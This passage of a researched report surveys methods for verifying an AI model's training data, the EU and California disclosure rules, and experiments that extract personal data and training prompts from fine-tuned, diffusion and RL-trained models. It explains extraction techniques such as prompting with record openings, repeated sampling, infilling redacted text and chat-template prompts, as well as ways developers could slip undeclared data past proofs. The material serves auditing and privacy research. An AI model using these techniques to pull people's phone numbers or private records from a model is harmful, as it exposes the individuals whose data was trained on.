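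*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that builds checks into the training run. At every update, the software records a hash of the batch of data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. It computes the fingerprint by projecting the weights onto fixed directions, which is fast enough to do at every update. It then replays a random sample of the updates, typically one per cent, to confirm that the recorded batches produce the recorded changes in the weights. A separate rolling hash lets outsiders check whether a given passage appears in the data, even inside a longer record. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With a model of about 2 billion parameters split across two processors, training took at most 19 per cent longer than usual.

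They criticise the 2023 method for its weakness against added data, and their own tests caught additions with near certainty at the amounts that attackers need to corrupt a model. The chance of catching a smaller addition depends on how many updates it touches. If the software replays each update with probability p, and undeclared data enters k of them,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the firm replays one per cent of the updates, it has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting an addition that touches 300 of them. If Dana's ticket enters a single batch, the chance is one per cent. The firm can raise these chances by replaying more updates, which takes more compute.

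Another weakness is that the software runs on the developer's own machines. An obfuscated program signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge its behaviour or alter its code. Their tests covered only pretraining. Because the system records batches as the run uses them, it could in principle also record rollouts, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

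A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify that a computation is correct without seeing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to every step of a fine-tuning run.

The developer first publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the manifest. Each leaf of the tree covers a record, its source, its licence and the version of the script that prepared it. At each training step, the developer selects a batch, either privately or using a public seed that lets anyone replay the selection. It produces a proof that every record in the batch belongs to the tree, that the calculation followed the declared rules, and that it turned the model with the previous hash into the model with the new one. Finally, the developer merges the proofs for all the steps into one, which an outsider can check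 in under 200 milliseconds.

This protects against undeclared records much better than re-running samples. If Dana's ticket isn't in the tree, the developer can't produce a valid proof for any step that used it. The guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't require trusting the developer's machines.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the method covers a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, instead of the original's roughly 16.8 million. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds of proving per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens. Doubling the text length at rank 8 raises the time to 40 seconds. The final proof is about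 4 to 6 megabytes. The method also rounds numbers more coarsely than normal training, which made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

These figures are hard to rely on because the paper never names the model or gives its size. Its settings are also not entirely consistent. With batches of 64, one pass over the 200,000 training examples takes 3,125 steps, but the paper describes a pass as 10,000 steps.

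*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the overhead of such proofs, gives figures for *VeriLoRA* (2025), a comparable system with known model sizes. *VeriLoRA* also proves LoRA steps while hiding the weights and the training data. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each step takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 3,125 steps would take between four and nine days, for a run that would otherwise finish in about ten minutes. A firm that fine-tunes one small model a year might accept this delay, but it rules out proving a long run on a large model.

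Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, therefore prove a score of the finished model rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The result does not show which dataset the developer used, but the auditor could choose Dana's ticket as the text, and the developer could not adjust the model after seeing the choice. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorised the ticket, although this is statistical evidence and some texts are easy to predict.

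### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that when the program loads, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere confirm which program is running.

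*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel and Nvidia chips to attest fine-tuning. A protected program loads the starting model, the settings and the dataset, trains the model, and hashes all the inputs and the result. The chip then signs the hashes together with the program's measurement. An outsider checks the signature and compares the dataset's hash with one they already know.

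Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the developer could swap a file between the hashing and the training. The program therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training reads records in random order, so the program multiplies the individual hashes together:

dataset hash = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × …

The product is the same in any order, and including the position reveals whether someone has shuffled the records on the disk.

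This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that it adds less than 11 per cent to the time common operations take, and their fine-tuning experiments used models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Hashing records one at a time can still be slow when the task itself needs little computation. For example, computing statistics over a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

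An outsider has to trust that Intel and Nvidia built the chips correctly and that nobody has extracted a signing key. The design does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or similar traces. This matters because the machine's owner may have a motive to cheat. Somebody also has to inspect the measured program, because an attestation would be just as valid if the program loaded a second, unhashed file of tickets.

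### Undeclared data outside the proven run

All these methods cover only the training between a starting model and a final model. The heat-pump firm could train on Dana's ticket first, declare the result as its starting model, and then prove that it trained that model on harmless data. To rule this out, an outsider needs either a starting model whose history is known, such as a public one released before Dana wrote her ticket, or a proof for each earlier stage of training.

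The firm could also fine-tune the model again after the training run that the proof covers, and deploy that version. Someone who holds the deployed weights can check for this by comparing their hash with the one in the proof, but a customer who only sees a chat window can't. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest linking an attestation of the training to an attestation for each answer, so that a user can confirm which model replied.

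The declared dataset may also be misleading. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that research on proofs of training generally assumes an authentic dataset, and it excludes developers who forge one. In the system of Akgül and colleagues, a developer can prove that no more than a set share of the training examples carried a medical tag, but the proof would still be valid if the developer had labelled patients' letters as general text. Similarly, the firm can honestly list every sample conversation that its support model wrote to train a cheaper model, prove that it used nothing else, and still pass on Dana's number.

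### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires much less than any of these proofs. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, which the Act's preamble describes as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Act as adopted lets the European Commission enforce the duty with fines from 2 August 2026.

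The Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers every training stage, including fine-tuning. Providers give the amount of data in broad ranges, name the main public datasets, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10 per cent. They also state whether they used data from their users and describe in general terms which services it came from. A provider that trained on ten million support conversations could cover them in a few sentences, and the summary would not show whether they included Dana's.

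The heat-pump firm would probably not have to publish even this. Under the Commission's guidelines from the same month, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on support tickets uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024 and effective from 1 January 2026, goes further in this respect. It applies to developers who make generative AI systems available to the public in California, and it treats fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance as a substantial modification. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which can be a general range), when the developer collected the data, and whether the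 datasets contain personal information or synthetic data. If the firm's assistant is open to the public, Dana could learn that it was trained on customer messages containing personal information from the years when she was a customer, but not whether her ticket was among those messages.

Neither law requires a commitment, a proof or a list of records. European data protection law lets Dana ask the firm whether it holds data about her, but the answer again depends on the firm's own records.

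That law applies to the model itself only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores numbers instead of text.

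Regulators decide this case by case, using the developer's documentation and its tests against attacks, including extraction tests. The standard is much more fine-grained than the disclosure laws in one way, because it concerns what the model would reveal about individual people such as Dana. But the developer shows its evidence to a regulator, not to her, and the opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

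According to the opinion, even if a developer used personal data unlawfully in training, data protection law doesn't apply to the model's later operation if the model is truly anonymous and its operation involves no personal data. Regulators can still penalise the original training.

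## Extraction experiments on fine-tuned models

The heat-pump firm can test whether its support model gives out customers' phone numbers by prompting it with tickets from the training file, each cut off just before the phone number, and counting how often the model continues with the right digits. Researchers do the same with records they have chosen themselves. They fine-tune a model on these records, prompt it with the opening of each one, and compare its continuation with the true ending. For example, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 tokens as the opening and the next 50 as the ending.

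The count should be compared with the count for the model before fine-tuning, which may already produce some of the details, as it did in the hospital experiments. It should also be compared with the count for similar records left out of the training data, because a model trained on thousands of tickets has learned the format of phone numbers in tickets and will sometimes produce a correct one by chance.

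### What counts as a match

Exact matching suits phone numbers, since a number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else, but it works badly for prose. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned a model on medical case reports and scored each output by the longest run of words it had in common with the true ending, as a percentage of the ending's length. One report described kidney problems in a newborn whose mother had taken the drug nimesulide. An output ending in "maternal nimesulide use" scored 100 per cent, "maternal nimesulide intake" scored 85 and "maternal use of nimesulide" scored 54, though all three reveal the same fact.

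Looser measures can instead overstate memorisation. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, hid a random half of the tokens in passages that a model had trained on. The model restored 56 per cent of the hidden tokens but only 0.37 per cent of the passages in full. A model can often guess a hidden token from the visible words around it, so a high share of correct tokens is weak evidence of memorisation.

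Testers also have to decide how the model's output tokens are selected. Most use greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at every step and so always gives the same answer. This can miss text that the model has memorised. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a 12-billion-parameter model reproduced the original text for 36 tokens but then ranked the correct next token second, so the rest of the greedy answer diverged from the original. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole ending.

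Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. Let q be the probability that one random sample reproduces the true ending. The tester can calculate q without generating anything, by feeding the model the true text and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token of the ending. Then

chance of at least one appearance in n samples = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that, after the opening of Dana's ticket, the support model gives her number a probability of 0.001 and some wrong number a higher one. A test that looks only at the single most likely answer misses her number, however often the firm repeats it. With random sampling, the number of tries for an even chance is

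n = log 0.5 / log 0.999 ≈ 693

and about 2,300 tries give a 90 per cent chance. A program can send that many requests in an afternoon. A blind guess at ten digits succeeds once in ten billion tries, so this model is ten million times better than guessing, and the greedy test still records a zero.

Hayes and colleagues measured how much this matters, using pretraining data. They tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 10,000 emails from its training data. The emails came from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the endings from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and unlimited random sampling extracted 9.04 per cent. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent.

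With so many samples, a model might produce the right text by luck. To check this, the researchers ran the same calculation on emails the model had never seen. With 500,000 samples each, 0.3 per cent of the unseen endings had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the endings from training emails. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of extraction by someone who samples the model only a few times. For the smaller model, the share of endings with a 99.9 per cent chance of appearing matched the greedy rate only after more than 169 samples.

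### How often the record appeared

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small open models on Enron emails. They trained for three passes with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The training data had 2,000 emails containing phone numbers and 14,500 others. Of the 2,000, half appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four and five times respectively. They then gave the models each of these emails up to the phone number and used greedy decoding. The table shows the share of phone numbers the models reproduced with every digit correct.

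| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The dip for Llama between three and four copies is a difference of seven phone numbers and means little, because each group contains different emails. A more serious problem is that the experiment doesn't measure how often the models produce numbers that were left out of fine-tuning. An Enron employee's number may recur in the signatures of other emails, and either model may have been pretrained on the public Enron files. These effects should be similar in every group, so they can't explain why extraction rises with repetition, but they could inflate the figures for a single copy.

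Someone who extracts a number this way doesn't know whether it is right. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the probability the model assigns to an output is a good guide. A randomly chosen correct output had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91 per cent of the time.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test of repetition in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other training examples, each appearing one to fifty times. The address or number was always in the answer, which the model is trained to reproduce, whereas the names in the hospital reports were only in the inputs. They used LoRA to train four models, each with one or two billion parameters.

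The rate rose steeply with repetition, but the number of copies needed varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-1B produced 16.4 per cent of the details that appeared five times, 64.4 per cent at ten copies and 94.7 per cent at twenty. Gemma-2-2B reached 88.1 per cent at ten copies. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none at ten, 7.7 per cent at twenty and 61.7 per cent at fifty. Because the details differed between repetition levels, Noor and colleagues also retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at each level. It produced none of them at one copy, 36 per cent at five and 98 per cent at fifty, which leaves little doubt that repetition caused the increase.

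The two experiments share one model, Llama-3.2-1B. At five copies, it produced 74 per cent of the details in one experiment and 16 per cent in the other. Both experiments used LoRA matrices of the same rank and three passes over the data. But the Enron run had a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) twenty times as high, and it adjusted the weights after every 4 records instead of every 64. The texts differed too, so the training settings may not explain the whole gap. Still, the firm can't apply a safe number of copies from either paper to its own model.

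It may not know how many copies there are either. Dana's phone number is in every ticket she has sent. Removing duplicate tickets would leave all these copies in place, because each ticket describes a different fault.

### Training passes, model size and method

Making three training passes over a ticket is much like including three copies of it in one pass, since the model is trained on it three times either way. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several fine-tuning methods for up to 15 passes. It used membership inference rather than extraction and reported the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

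For methods that change the model's weights, the AUC kept rising with further passes, while performance on held-out text first improved and then got worse. Stopping early therefore helps only partly, because LoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters already had an AUC of 0.79 on Wikipedia text after five passes, before overfitting set in.

Packing, which joins training examples into long sequences, can affect memorisation as much as the number of passes over the data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation after 20 passes, but with LoRA, packing reduced memorisation so much that the researchers could no longer evaluate their defence properly.

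Larger models generally memorise more. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 models, the AUC rose from 0.60 for the smallest (117 million parameters) to 0.99 for the largest (1.5 billion). Al Sahili and colleagues found the same trend when extracting pretraining data. Picking the likeliest of 20 samples, they recovered 19.8 per cent of 50-token endings from a model with 125 million parameters and 70.6 per cent from a related one with 6 billion, though the benchmark's makers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. Across model families, size alone is a poor predictor of memorisation. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B are about the same size, but at ten copies one produced most of the planted details and the other hardly any.

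In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, the methods with the lowest scores freeze all the weights and train only a few vectors, which the model receives with each input. On Wikipedia text, these methods had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.50 at every model size. On the 7-billion-parameter model, two of the three also predicted held-out text slightly better than LoRA. On a task that turns structured facts into sentences, the methods' AUC reached 0.63.

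A low AUC doesn't rule out extraction, however. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, a membership test on Gemma-3-1B had an AUC of 0.51 across all the planted details, yet the model produced 62 per cent of those with fifty copies. Most of the details appeared only a few times, and they dominated the average. Membership scores were also poor at predicting which training records would leak. The best of three scores ranked an extracted detail above an unextracted one in 69 per cent of comparisons, and the worst in 54 per cent.

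### Filling gaps in diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right, so testers prompt them with the opening of a text. A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each gap. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended probabilistic extraction to these models and found that they leak less personal data than left-to-right models of similar size when both get only the opening.

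Wang and Asokan thought this comparison understated the risk, because an attacker can have a diffusion model fill a gap anywhere in a passage. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and tested them on 100-token passages with 50 tokens visible. After full fine-tuning on a general collection of texts, LLaDA completed 0.18 per cent of passages exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41 per cent when given the first 25 and the last 25. On Enron emails, the same change raised the share of email addresses it recovered from 1.95 to 6.33 per cent. For emails outside the training data, the share was about 0.1 per cent either way.

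They then hid only the email address or phone number and showed the model everything around it. LLaDA correctly filled in 40.5 per cent of the email addresses and 28.9 per cent of the phone numbers, compared with 1.4 and 0.3 per cent before fine-tuning. Someone could do this with a redacted copy of the training data. If the heat-pump firm had trained a diffusion model on its tickets and published them with the phone numbers blacked out, the model might restore Dana's number.

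The gap can also cover the whole prompt. Wang and Asokan tested models fine-tuned on short question-and-answer pairs by showing them only the answers, and LLaDA reconstructed 3.4 per cent of the questions word for word. Anyone who had the engineer's reply to Dana could try to recover her message in the same way.

Ordinary models still leaked more email addresses. Given the text before each address, Llama-2-7B produced 35.9 per cent of them and LLaDA 16.3 per cent. Llama's rate rose to about 50 per cent when the testers generated 16 candidates for each address and kept the one that best fitted the text after it.

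With the same weights, LLaDA recovered 16.3 per cent of the addresses with one prompt and 40.5 per cent with another. An extraction rate, once corrected for lucky guesses, is therefore a lower bound on what a model has memorised, and a better prompt or more samples can raise it. The rate can also overstate what an ordinary user would see, because few users have the start of the record to use as a prompt.

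An extraction rate of zero in a sample also doesn't rule out leaks from the rest of the data. Suppose the firm tests 200 randomly chosen tickets and extracts none. If 1.5 per cent of all its tickets were extractable with those prompts, a sample of 200 would still contain no extractable tickets about 5 per cent of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a file of 10,000 tickets, 1.5 per cent is 150 tickets.

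### Whether LoRA prevents extraction

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) concluded that LoRA greatly reduces memorisation and called it a potential way to preserve privacy. This seems to contradict the Enron experiment, in which models trained with LoRA produced up to 94 per cent of the phone numbers.

Much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes. They then prompted each model with only a start-of-text marker to generate 1,000 texts, and checked these with a plagiarism detector that looks for copied wording, paraphrases and borrowed ideas. The detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the outputs after full fine-tuning with twenty copies of each paper, but in almost none after fine-tuning with LoRA. A looser measure of similarity in meaning gave similar results, including for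 a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Without an opening to work from, a model has to write one itself before it can complete a memorised record:

chance of the whole record = chance of the opening × chance of the ending after that opening

Suppose a model writes the opening of Dana's ticket unprompted only once in a million texts, but always follows that opening with her correct number. A thousand unprompted samples would then have a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing her number, while a single prompt containing the opening would reveal it. A model could therefore pass Wang and Li's test and fail the one used by Al Sahili and colleagues. Wang and Li leave open whether stronger attacks would extract more.

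This doesn't explain why full fine-tuning led to so much copying in the same test. Three of the studies compare the two methods directly.

| Study | Measure | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Learning rate (LoRA / full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Paraphrased copying in free samples, twenty copies | Near 0% | Over 50% | 0.0002 / 0.0002 |
| Hou and colleagues | Membership AUC, models of 1 and 7 billion parameters | 0.49 and 0.79 | Above 0.99 for both | 0.00005 / 0.00005 |
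| Wang and Asokan | Exact passages from LLaDA, both ends visible | 0.72% | 0.41% | 0.0002 / 0.00005 |

LoRA memorised less than full fine-tuning in the two studies that gave both methods the same learning rate, but it reproduced more text exactly in the study that gave it a rate four times as high. LoRA usually needs a higher rate to learn a task well, so at an equal rate it may memorise less partly because it learns less. In Wang and Li's experiments, full fine-tuning also scored best on the writing task. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Asokan, using the same settings as in the table, recovered fewer email addresses from LLaDA after LoRA (4.6 per cent) than after full fine-tuning (6.3 per cent).

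Memorisation also depends on which matrices LoRA adapts. Hou and colleagues adapted the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word. Savine found that adapting these led to the least memorisation. With the same number of trained parameters, adapting either type gave a membership AUC of 0.68, while adapting the value matrices, which determine what information the model takes from those words, gave 0.80. Al Sahili and colleagues adapted all three types and the feed-forward layers, which may be one reason their extraction rates were so high.

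A fairer comparison would tune each method separately until both performed equally well on the task, and then give both models the same openings.

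## Experiments on data used in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts instead of on text somebody else wrote. If the heat-pump firm uses RL to teach its model to diagnose faults, it never trains the model to write out Dana's message, so RL should leave less of her ticket in the weights. Experiments mostly confirm this for exact text, but they also show that RL leaves other kinds of traces.

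### How much a reward can teach

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) estimated the difference in bits. In supervised training, the information in an answer is roughly its total loss in base-2 logarithms. Typical datasets contain about one bit per token, so a 500-token answer can convey about 500 bits.

In RL with a pass/fail reward, the checker returns one result for the whole rollout, however long it is. If the model passes with probability p, that result carries

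H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit if the model passes half the time, 0.47 if it passes one time in ten, and 0 if it always passes or always fails. The rest of the rollout adds no information about the checker, because the weights change in proportion to

advantage × gradient of log π(rollout)

and the model wrote the rollout itself. Only the advantage depends on what the checker contains.

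These amounts stay small over a whole run. Schulman's example has about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which comes to less than a megabyte. Schulman's experiments fit the estimate, since the smallest possible LoRA, with about 3 million trainable numbers on a model of 8 billion parameters, performed as well as full fine-tuning when trained on mathematics with RL. This is good evidence that RL needs little storage to improve a model, but the experiments didn't measure what the weights memorised.

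The limit also applies only to what the model can learn about the checker. Suppose the checker contains Dana's phone number and the model can't see her ticket. A ten-digit number holds about 33 bits, and the model would have to guess all ten digits to pass. It would almost never succeed, so it would learn almost nothing from the rewards. But if the firm gave partial credit for each correct digit, the model could find the number one digit at a time.

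The one-bit limit doesn't cover text in the prompt. If Dana's ticket is in the prompt, the model's attempts depend on it and may quote it, and training on a successful attempt that quotes it makes the quoted words more likely in that context.

The limit also doesn't hold if developers add other training signals. Many teams mix written demonstrations into RL, and each demonstration carries about a bit per token. Others train agents to predict their tools' output, which can include whole files. Schulman notes that his estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which use the update above, and that training a model to predict its surroundings could extract more information.

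Pass/fail rewards alone can provide many bits of information about a task when a run repeats a small set of tasks. Seventy passes over the set, with 32 attempts at each task per pass, give up to 2,240 bits for a single task at one bit per attempt, more than four times the estimate for a 500-token answer.

### An early study of code completion

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure memorisation at each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the scores. The researchers used a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model and 6,554 synthetic Python programs, some of which contained invented file paths with people's names. They added the programs to the training data for one stage at a time. They counted a program as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly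 and a control model not trained on these programs did not.

Text from supervised fine-tuning often survived the RL that followed. Of the 319 whole programs the model had memorised, between 43 and 47 per cent remained memorised after RL on other data. For the file paths, survival depended on the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The model reproduced 54.8 per cent of the paths before RL. This rate didn't change with a strong penalty, but fell to 12.6 per cent with the weakest. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* that RL can even make older private data easier to extract, using training tasks that contained no personal information.

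Models rarely memorised data used in reward-model training or RL. A model memorised 17.6 per cent of the programs when the researchers fine-tuned it directly on them, but only 0.9 per cent when they used the programs to train the reward model and only the prompts for RL. The rate for file paths fell from 50 per cent to zero. In a separate test of the RL prompts, the model memorised less than 0.5 per cent of them after 70 passes, and a larger model memorised less than 1 per cent.

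These results support the information argument, but they come from one kind of test. The researchers gave the model the start of each program and took only its most likely completion, a method that can miss memorised text. The reward-model result with the weakest penalty is also hard to interpret, because that model collapsed and answered every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python. Another run without that problem still showed no clear memorisation.

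A reward model can memorise things that the main model does not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of human preference data to compare how they scored each pair of answers with and without that pair in the training data. The reward models had memorised which chatbots people tended to prefer. In one dataset they had also memorised patterns specific to users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate recruitment wave. A firm might expose such patterns by publishing its reward model, though keeping the model private avoids exposing them directly.

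### Preference data without a reward model

Pappu and colleagues also trained two Gemma models with IPO, a close relative of DPO, and these memorised 18.2 and 19.5 per cent of the whole programs. This is about twenty times the rate for training through a reward model, though that rate came from a different family of models. The IPO models reproduced only 0.6 per cent of the file paths, so direct preference training doesn't lead models to reproduce every kind of detail equally.

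Membership tests for preference data use the two answers together. PREMIA, a test that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe, calculates

score = π(chosen | q) / π_ref(chosen | q) − π(rejected | q) / π_ref(rejected | q)

where π is the trained model and π_ref the model before preference training. Suppose a rater preferred one of two replies to Dana. If training made that reply three times as likely and halved the probability of the other, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Without training on the pair, both ratios should usually be closer to each other.

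*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a test of this kind on DPO-tuned models, using 1,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones. The test still detected signs of membership in models trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. Such a test requires both answers, though, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to discovering what raters saw.

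### Training tasks that come back out

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got models to produce post-training data without giving them the start of any record, a surprising result given the earlier low rates for RL prompts. They used the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Developers usually introduce these markers only after pretraining, so a model tends to associate them with post-training data. When prompted with only the markers that open a user's turn, the model wrote a user's message.

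They did this a million times with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every output with every record in the supervised dataset and counted a pair as a match if the similarity of their lists was at least 0.95.

Comparing embeddings found at least ten times as much apparent memorisation as string matching. In one example, the model wrote an arithmetic question identical to a training question except for the wrong multiple-choice answers and some surrounding text. The two questions are equally useful to someone who wants to copy a developer's exercises. Their embedding similarity was 0.986, but a character-by-character comparison gave 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

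However, the higher count depends on a broader definition of memorisation. The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by reading samples. High similarity alone doesn't show that a particular record caused the output, because a model that has learned how school mathematics questions look could write a near match to one that wasn't in its training data. A match in meaning is also of little use for a phone number, where the exact digits matter.

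The RL experiments used Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained directly from a Qwen base model on public tasks. In 100,000 samples, the model typically wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched RL tasks word for word, including a polynomial division problem that the model then solved.

The base model might have seen some of these questions in pretraining, so Barbero and colleagues also compared each question's probability before and after RL. Many of the probabilities rose, some from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If these figures are the chance of writing the question in one sample, a 50% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 70 billion samples before RL and 70,000 after. The researchers couldn't explain the rise. Attempts may often restate the problem before solving it, so that RL rewards the restatement along with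 the solution. Or RL may make mathematics questions in general more likely, including ones the model never trained on. Comparing the training questions with similar unused ones could distinguish between these explanations.

The two studies' findings on exact text are compatible. Open-Reasoner-Zero had 142,770 training questions, so a memorisation rate of 0.5 per cent would be about 700 questions, enough for a few to appear in a large sample. The later attack also needs control over the template, which is available to users of open models but normally not to users of commercial chatbots.

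### Recognising which tasks a run used

Someone may be able to find out whether a firm used her RL task without recovering the task's text. Ordinary membership inference tests for an unusually low loss on a known answer, but in RL the model has no fixed answer to imitate, so researchers have looked for changes in how it attempts a task.

The behavioural audit that Liu and colleagues proposed in November 2025 compares a model with its checkpoint from before RL. The auditor has both models attempt a task several times, usually four to eight, records how often each succeeds, and measures how much the trained model's word choices differ from the earlier model's. A classifier trained on other tasks, whose membership in the RL data the auditor already knows, combines these measurements.

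On mathematics problems, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the audit had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with at most 0.65 for the older tests. With only one false alarm allowed per thousand unused tasks, the audit caught between 7 and 15 per cent of the used ones. That is enough to find some of the tasks in a large private collection, but not to determine whether a single person's task was used.

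The audit worked much better on tasks from which the model still had something to learn. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.94 for tasks on which the model's success changed or was mixed, and 0.49 for tasks it solved every time before and after training. If the firm's model could already diagnose Dana's fault, the audit might not detect that it was trained on her task. The audit can also wrongly flag easy tasks that the model never trained on, because practice on similar problems improves its performance on those too.

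Outsiders who lack the earlier checkpoint need another approach. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, observed that RL makes a model's attempts at a task more alike, especially their algebraic steps, and that this happens more for tasks in the training set. Their detector, released in February 2026, needs only sampled answers. It finds the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, measured in character edits as a share of length, and averages the k smallest distances:

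score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

If the nearest-neighbour distances for four attempts are 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and k is 2, the score is 0.2. A low score suggests that the model trained on the task.

The average AUC over eight models was 0.70, against 0.60 for the best older method. Part of the signal may come from the choice of test problems. For four public models, the problems not used in training came from different sources than the training tasks and included hard competition questions, which may draw more varied answers from any model. But the detector also had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.80 on four models that the researchers trained themselves with known contamination, so the problem sources can't explain the whole signal.

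*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) examined why loss-based tests fail. The researchers mixed 64 mathematics problems into 640 training prompts for GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, and held out another 64 problems. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for putting it in a box, and never on the written reference solution.

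| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 64 problems used | 0.141 | 0.170 |
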